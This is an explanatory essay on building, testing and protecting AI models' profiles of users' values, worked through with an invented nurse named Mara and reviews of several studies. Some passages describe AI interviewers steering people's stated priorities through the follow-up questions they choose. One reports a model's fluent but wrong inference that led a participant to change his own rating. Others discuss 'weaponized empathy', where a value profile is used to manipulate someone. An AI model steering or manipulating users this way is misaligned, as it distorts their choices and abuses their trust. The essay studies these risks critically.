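The difference between the two interviews doesn't show any bias the model adds equally to both. If the model adds 4 points to the weight she gives her patients in each interview, the two weights can match exactly and still be 4 points too high.

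Human interviewers also influence people's answers, but not all in the same way. Suppose 20 interviewers each shift the weight by about 4 points, some up and some down. Over a large group of nurses, the average will typically be wrong by only 4 ÷ √20, or 0.9 points. If one model interviews everyone, the average stays 4 points too high however many nurses take part, and the formula for interviewer variance can't detect that error. For Mara alone, a 4-point shift distorts the result equally whether a person or a model causes it, but she might discover a human interviewer's bias by talking to someone else.

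Using a second model helps only if its biases differ from the first model's, and they may not. All three models that Rahman and colleagues tested moved people towards personal focus. *IssueBench* (2025) used about 2.5 million prompts to test how models write about 212 political issues, and found "strikingly similar" biases across models on the vast majority of those issues. Agreement between two models about Mara's values is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person.

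### A direct test

None of the experiments above measured whether an AI interviewer changes the values people name in their own words, how they weight those values or how they link them. A direct test is feasible, and *InterviewPlayground* (2026) is a partial precedent. It compared five AI interviewers on three topics, using 450 real participants and simulated ones. On each topic, every interviewer questioned the same 30 simulated participants, so the comparison was tightly controlled. Such simulations could weed out poor interviewers cheaply, but testing whether an interview changes what someone values requires real people.

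Suppose 400 nurses who are considering a new job agree to take part. The researchers randomly assign 100 to each of four groups: an interview by model A, an interview by model B from a different company, an interview by one of ten trained people, or a written form with the same main questions and no follow-ups. All interviews are by text, so that tone of voice or typing doesn't account for differences between the groups. Every nurse gets the same promise about who will see the answers. At the end, each nurse names up to five areas of life and sets their weights on a screen, with no interviewer present.

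Two weeks later, a human interviewer who hasn't seen the first results interviews everyone again. If the groups still differ, the first interview probably changed how the nurses see their own priorities. If not, it probably changed only what they said that day. Having the same AI repeat the interview wouldn't distinguish between these two effects, because it could push people the same way again.

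The researchers also keep every word of each interview. Coders who haven't seen the AI's summary then build a second profile from the nurse's answers, so that the researchers can tell whether a distortion arose in the summary or in the conversation. It is easy to confuse a transcript with a summary. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, the submission form asked for a "transcript", but the chatbot had been set up to produce a structured summary. For spoken interviews, the researchers would also need to keep the original audio, because live transcription introduces errors. Tirumala and colleagues cite an average error rate of about 11%, or more than five wrong words in a 50-word answer.

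Finally, each nurse checks a summary containing one false entry, chosen at random from entries plausible for a nurse. The researchers count how often nurses remove the false entry and how often they remove correct ones, since someone who deletes half the summary can remove the false entry without reading carefully. Afterwards, the researchers reveal the false entry and delete it from the record.

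The sample needs to be this large because small studies, such as the one by Guven and colleagues, can miss important differences. If nurses' weights have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on a difference between two groups of 20 is about 6 points either way. With groups of 100, it is just under 3.

### One invented result

Suppose all 400 nurses name their patients' recoveries as one of their areas, and the average weights are as follows. These numbers are made up.

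| Group | First interview | Two weeks later, with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 31 | 26 |
| Model B | 30 | 26 |
| Human interviewer | 25 | 25 |
| Written form | 24 | 25 |

The two models raised the weight by 6 points compared with the human interviewers and the form, with a 95% margin of error of about 2. The human interviewers and the form produced similar weights, so the presence of a human is unlikely to explain the gap. A company that had compared only the two models would have found a difference of 1 point, well within the margin of error, and might have concluded that its interviewer had no effect.

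After two weeks, the difference has fallen to 1 point, again with a margin of about 2. Most of the effect has gone, but a lasting shift of up to 3 points is still possible.

One possible cause, based on the records, is that both models asked an average of four follow-up questions about patients and one about working hours, while the human interviewers asked two about each. To test this, the next experiment should give half the nurses equal numbers of questions on both topics. The researchers should also tell the nurses about the imbalance and ask whether they want to change their weights. If most of them lower the weight for patients, they evidently think the extra questions are irrelevant to how much their patients matter.

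For Mara, the 6 points would make little difference. Raising the weight for patients from 25 to 31, and shrinking the others in proportion, increases the clinic's lead over the ward from 10 points to about 13. But if a nurse's weights had left the two jobs exactly tied, as in the second of Mara's invented retests, the same change would put the clinic almost 4 points ahead. Her assistant would then have a clear recommendation for her, entirely because of the questions it chose to ask.

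The researchers can compare each nurse's profile with others in the same group to see whether the AI made the profiles less distinctive, which average weights can't show. If the lists of values from the AI interviews overlap by 0.45 on average and those from the human interviews by 0.35, the AI has made the nurses sound more alike. Rahman and colleagues did not detect people converging on the same priorities or writing more similar advice. But four broad scores could easily miss a loss of detail in people's own words, and the advice was about a stranger's dilemma rather than the writers' own values.

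The false entries can also be used to estimate how many genuine mistakes remain in the summaries after the nurses approve them. Suppose nurses interviewed by an AI remove the false entry 40% of the time and also correct an average of 0.8 genuine mistakes each. If genuine mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones, the summaries originally contained an average of 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2 mistakes each, and 1.2 of them remain. Genuine mistakes are probably harder to spot, because the AI bases them on something the nurse said, so the true number left is likely to be higher.

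## Giving the profile to an assistant and checking that it helps

Suppose the hospital offers Mara, the invented nurse, a third job, as ward manager. Her assistant's profile of her values could come from a questionnaire, from interviews in her own words, or from months of ordinary chats in which nobody asked about them. The table shows what each profile might contain that is relevant to the offer, and what the assistant would probably advise.

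| Source | What the profile contains | Likely advice on the manager's job |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Caring +1.3, independence of action +0.3, dominance −2.2 | Lukewarm. She would have a team to care for, but would also have to give orders |
| Interview | "See how people turn out", "trusted to decide", "you don't leave people halfway"; needs Tuesday afternoons free during her mother's treatment | Turn it down. She would be trusted to decide, but would hardly ever learn what became of a patient |
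| Ordinary chats | Many complaints about the rota, several requests for help with emails to her boss, almost nothing about patients | Take it. She could write the rota herself |

The chat profile goes wrong because people often bring their annoyances to an assistant. In her grid, Mara gave the manager's job only 2 out of 5 for control of her hours, since the manager has to cover any shift that nobody else will take. She gave it 1 for seeing how people turn out, and the assistant would learn that this matters to her only from the interview profile.

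An invented example can make any method look best. Researchers have tested all three kinds of profile, but not on the same people or the same task.

### Steering a model with questionnaire scores

Poole and Jahanbakhsh worked with the scores of 959 Americans who had completed the PVQ-RR, and chose 152 profiles that differed from one another as much as possible. Their system first decides which values matter for the question. A language model rates the relevance of each of the nineteen values as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system then calculates:

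priority = the person's centred score × relevance to the question

It steers the reply towards the two values with the highest priority. It also selects up to two relevant values that the person scores below their own average and tells the model to give them less weight. If no value is relevant, as with a purely factual question, the model answers as usual.

Suppose the relevance ratings for the manager's job are 0.5 for caring, 1 for independence of action and 1 for dominance. Mara's priorities are then 0.65, 0.3 and −2.2, so the model would favour caring and independence and play down dominance. These priorities still don't specify whether "caring" means caring for her staff or for her patients.

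Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared three ways of steering:

- A targeted prompt names the selected values, defines them and tells the model to give advice consistent with them.
- Activation steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers measured how that activity differs between replies that express a value and replies that don't, then added the difference. They combined this with the targeted prompt.
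- Further training produces a small add-on module for each value, using pairs of replies in which the preferred one expresses that value. They combined this with the prompt too. The same nineteen modules can serve every user, which avoids the cost of training one for each person.

The test questions were dilemmas that set two values against each other. A second model rated how strongly each reply expressed the relevant values. The main measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the reply emphasizes those values in the person's own order of priority and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Another measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, also accounts for how much more one value counts than another, and is 0 for a perfect match. A third, the overlap between the person's top values and the reply's, gave similar results. Another model scored the logic of each reply from 1 to 5.

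| What the model received | Rank correlation | Divergence | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 0.176 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 0.172 | 3.95 |
| All nineteen values | 0.29 | 0.152 | 3.64 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.37 | 0.141 | 3.81 |
| Targeted prompt and activation steering | 0.48 | 0.133 | 3.16 |
| Targeted prompt and further training | 0.52 | 0.126 | 3.41 |

Age, gender, ethnicity and politics barely helped here. Giving the model the whole profile worked less well than selecting a few values from it, so an assistant has good reason not to paste everything it knows about Mara into every request. These results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, but the prompts ranked in the same order on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

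The stronger methods made the reasoning worse, though perhaps by less than it appears from the table. When 52 people rated a sample of the replies, the average fell only from 4.10 without personalization to 3.88 with the prompt and further training. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the automatic judge marked down advice based on self-interested values. The models were also worse at expressing those values, so a user who cares most about status or money would get a less faithful assistant than one who cares most about nature.

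Limiting the system to two values can also exclude one that matters to the decision. In one example, someone has to choose between a six-month funded residency and staying home, where elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins rely on them. The user's profile rated achievement and self-direction high and dependability moderately high. The system selected the first two, and every version that used the profile recommended the residency. That may be the right answer, but the targets left out dependability, which the person values and which the dilemma is largely about.

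A bigger problem is that the study measured whether replies expressed a person's values, not whether they helped anyone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they weren't trying to predict what users would choose. The change in replies may also be hard to notice. In a second check, 51 people rated how much replies emphasized the targeted values, and the targeted prompt raised the average only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale.

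Most requests don't need the profile, and an assistant should probably answer them without it. In 10,000 opening messages to a chatbot, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 that asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a clear conflict between values. Because they looked only at opening messages, they would have missed conflicts that emerged later in a conversation.

### Predicting people from a two-hour interview

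*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of interviews as a source. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, starting with their life stories and moving on to topics such as family, work and politics. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. A language model predicted each person's answers from that person's interview.

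The original analysis used GPT-4o. The figures below come from the researchers' rerun with Claude Opus 5.5, after they corrected several errors in the analysis. In the last column, 0% is the score from always guessing the most common answer, and 100% is people's agreement with their own earlier answers.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0% |
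| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The short paragraph did hardly better than treating everyone alike, which should worry anyone whose assistant relies on a box where users describe themselves. The interview and ordinary survey answers each did much better, and the two together did best. That supports keeping Mara's questionnaire scores alongside her own words.

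Most of the two-hour interview may be unnecessary. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the full transcript with a bulleted summary lowered it only to 68.7%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the warning that summaries strip out what is individual, because the survey asks about common subjects such as religion and confidence in institutions. A summary could be enough to predict all of those answers and still omit a personal detail like the strangers in the chemotherapy ward.

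Knowing people's values accounts for only part of the accuracy. In the interviews, people directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who says they are a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The interviews didn't help predict choices that involved real money. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographics were off by 0.27, those from interviews by 0.28, and those from interviews combined with surveys by 0.29. Guessing the average choice was off by 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves without showing how they act when incentives change. A job offer also involves incentives, although it is not much like a laboratory game,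 so good predictions of what Mara would say are weak evidence about what she would do.

Later work has given mixed results. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared simulated people with real ones on 164 outcomes, many of them unlike anything in the personal data. Simulations given rich personal data correlated better with the real answers than those given only demographics, but the correlation was still modest and they were not significantly more accurate. These results may differ from Park and colleagues' partly because the personal data and the questions covered different subjects. Park and colleagues advise against an expensive interview about fashion if the later questions will be about exercise. *InterviewSim* (2026) avoids the expense by using interviews that are already public, and tests a model against interview answers it hasn't seen. This test is closer to open conversation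 than a multiple-choice survey is, but the method needs public interviews, and Mara, like most people, has never given one.

### Profiles in ordinary sentences

An assistant would probably store a page of text about Mara rather than two hours of transcript. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested how much information about a person such a page can hold. One model read some of a person's past ratings, such as whether comments were hateful, and wrote a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model used only that description to predict the person's ratings of new items.

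They scored each prediction by how little probability it gave to the actual answer, so a lower score, or loss, is better. The share of useful information that the description keeps is:

(loss knowing nothing − loss with the description) ÷ (loss knowing nothing − loss with all the past ratings)

If the loss were 1.00 with no information about the rater, 0.93 with the description and 0.90 with the ratings, the description would have kept 0.07 ÷ 0.10, or 70%, of the ratings' reduction in loss. On the four large data sets, the actual figure was above 70%. Descriptions also predicted better than demographics, except on a survey of political opinions, where knowing someone's party was very informative. In one of the four data sets, the "raters" are single values, rights and duties, so only the other three provide evidence about people.

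Sorensen and colleagues tested replacing each person's description with the best match from a small shared set. Eight shared descriptions did about as well as individual ones for political opinions and for judging toxic chatbot conversations, but clearly worse for hate speech. So writing a description for each person doesn't guarantee that it captures anything specific to that person, and some tasks may not need it to. It isn't known whether job advice is one of those tasks.

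Editing a description helps only if the edits have the intended effect. Given two descriptions and two sets of predictions, another model matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the data set. The text therefore affects predictions in ways a reader would expect. If Mara changes "wants to lead" to "wants to be trusted", the advice should change accordingly.

But the model inferred these descriptions from people's ratings, without asking them. Several different values can explain the same ratings, so the model's choice among them is a guess. Sorensen and colleagues suggest it may be better for people to create their own profiles in an interview and choose what to reveal.

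### Guessing values from ordinary chats

*AI and My Values* tested the third source with a set of interview tasks called the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT). Twenty people chatted with "Day", a bot that behaved like a curious friend and had no instructions to find out about values. Each person's first and last chats were 24 days apart on average. A language model then predicted each person's answers to the PVQ-RR from their messages.

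The model's answers matched the person's own exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two people answering at random on a six-point scale would be within one point of each other 44% of the time, so the second figure is only 20 percentage points better than chance. Across the nineteen values, the correlation between inferred and reported scores was about 0.58. The model tended to overstate self-direction and understate tradition, which the paper suggests it picked up in training.

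Participants also saw two charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one from the AI, without knowing which was which. Fifteen thought the questionnaire chart represented them better, and five preferred the AI's. A split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time if people chose at random. The five may still have been right, since one had misread some of the questions and another thought that, like many Koreans, she had kept to the middle of the scale. There were only twenty participants, mostly students and young professionals recruited through the researchers' contacts, so the split and the biases may not apply to mid-career nurses.

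The chats were better at capturing how people talk. Participants rated answers that the AI had written on their behalf, and the answers based on chats averaged slightly higher overall than those based on questionnaire scores. Some participants recognized their own tone and phrasing in the chat-based answers. An assistant could reasonably learn Mara's tone from her messages, but a reply that sounds like her may make a wrong account of her values more convincing.

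The most serious errors came from assuming that people didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. One man had never mentioned national security, so the model rated it 2 out of 6 for him, while he had rated it 5. When he read the model's explanation, he began to agree that he didn't care about it. The model also read too much into incidental remarks, citing another participant's cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't value wealth.

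*Value Faces* (2026) offers a simple partial remedy. It also uses language models to rate values from conversations, but has them record "no data" when a value never came up. Mara's chat profile would then leave caring for patients blank instead of rating it low, and the blank would prompt her assistant to ask about it. Ordinary chats seem better suited to suggesting questions than to filling in a profile.

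### Judging whether the profile helps

A profile can produce a low average error without fitting the individual if the predictions stay close to what is typical of the population. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models did this when predicting people's personality scores. Park and colleagues found the same with simulations based on demographics. These agreed with a simulation given no personal information 75% of the time, but with the real person only 61% of the time. When the simulations were given the interview and survey answers, they agreed with the one given no personal information 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

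A test for Mara should therefore include other people's profiles. Suppose she picks one job from each of 20 pairs of invented jobs, and the assistant tries to predict her choices without seeing them. It gets 13 right using another nurse's profile, 14 using a profile of the average nurse and 16 using hers. Two weeks later, Mara makes the same choice in 18 of the 20 pairs. Her own profile therefore gives (16 − 14) ÷ (18 − 14), or half, of the possible gain over the average nurse's profile.

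Twenty choices are too few to establish this for Mara alone, because the margin of error on a score of 16 is between three and four choices either way. A company could get a reliable answer by running the test with several hundred users. The pairs should include jobs that differ on the values listed in the profile as distinctive, because any profile would score well if every pair set a kind employer against a cruel one.

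An assistant can predict Mara's choices without helping her. If it learned to help her avoid news of former patients, it would predict her well while working against something she values. So she should also judge the advice. For some questions, her assistant could write two answers, one using her profile and one using another nurse's, and have her pick the more useful one without knowing which is which. Asking her again after she has lived with the decision for a few months would guard against advice that merely sounded agreeable.

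She must also be able to correct the profile. Each entry should show her own words, where they came from and when she said them, and be easy to change or delete. For entries inferred from chats, the assistant should ask what she thinks before showing its guess, since the man in *AI and My Values* changed his mind after reading a fluent explanation. The paper recommends showing reasons against an inference as well as reasons for it.

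Finally, each entry should have its own review or expiry date, because parts of a profile go out of date at different speeds. Mara's requirement for free Tuesday afternoons should expire when her mother's treatment ends. She could review her weights every six months or after any major life change, and "you don't leave people halfway" perhaps every year or two. These intervals are guesses, since nobody has measured how quickly such profiles become wrong. Between reviews, the assistant shouldn't rewrite an entry because of one remark that doesn't fit, because people's answers vary over short periods. Park and colleagues' participants answered about one question in five differently when asked again two weeks later.

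### Privacy and persuasion

A value profile is sensitive even without a name on it. Park and colleagues replaced names in their transcripts but warned participants that complete anonymity was hard to achieve and that future models might infer more from the same data. For 25 years after the study, participants can ask the researchers to remove their data. A commercial assistant should offer at least as much, and deletion should cover everything made from the profile, including summaries and any trained modules.

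Mara's profile also contains information about people who never agreed to it. "You don't leave people halfway" makes little sense unless the profile mentions her mother's chemotherapy. *AI and My Values* raises the same problem with participants who talked about a parent's politics or a roommate's habits. The assistant can reduce this problem by storing only what it needs to give advice. "Needs Tuesday afternoons free until spring" is enough to compare rotas and doesn't mention anyone's illness.

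Anyone who has the profile can also use it against Mara. Suppose the hospital wants her to stay and has access to her assistant's notes. It could offer more money, but it would probably do better to tell her that leaving now would abandon a dozen new nurses halfway through their first year. The message would use her own value, nearly in her own words, to push her towards the job that suits her less. A dominance score of −2.2 would be much less useful for this because it lacks the detail that makes an interview profile useful for both advice and manipulation.

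Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect advice that matches a person's values to be more persuasive to that person, and think no change to the steering method can separate the two uses. They recommend asking for consent that people can withdraw and telling them when content has been tailored to their values. *AI and My Values* uses the term "weaponized empathy" for an AI that uses its apparent understanding of someone to steer them. Of its 20 participants, 17 were concerned about companies building value profiles, even though most hadn't felt uneasy about the AI analysing their chats for the study.

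Telling Mara that a message is tailored may not be enough, since warnings did little to protect people from biased writing suggestions. Limiting who can use the profile, and for what, would protect her more. Her employer and advertisers should have no access to it, the assistant should not use it in its own sales messages, and she should be able to see a record of each time the assistant used it. When the assistant uses the profile to advise her on a decision as large as a new job, it should name the entries it relied on and give the best case for the option it didn't recommend.
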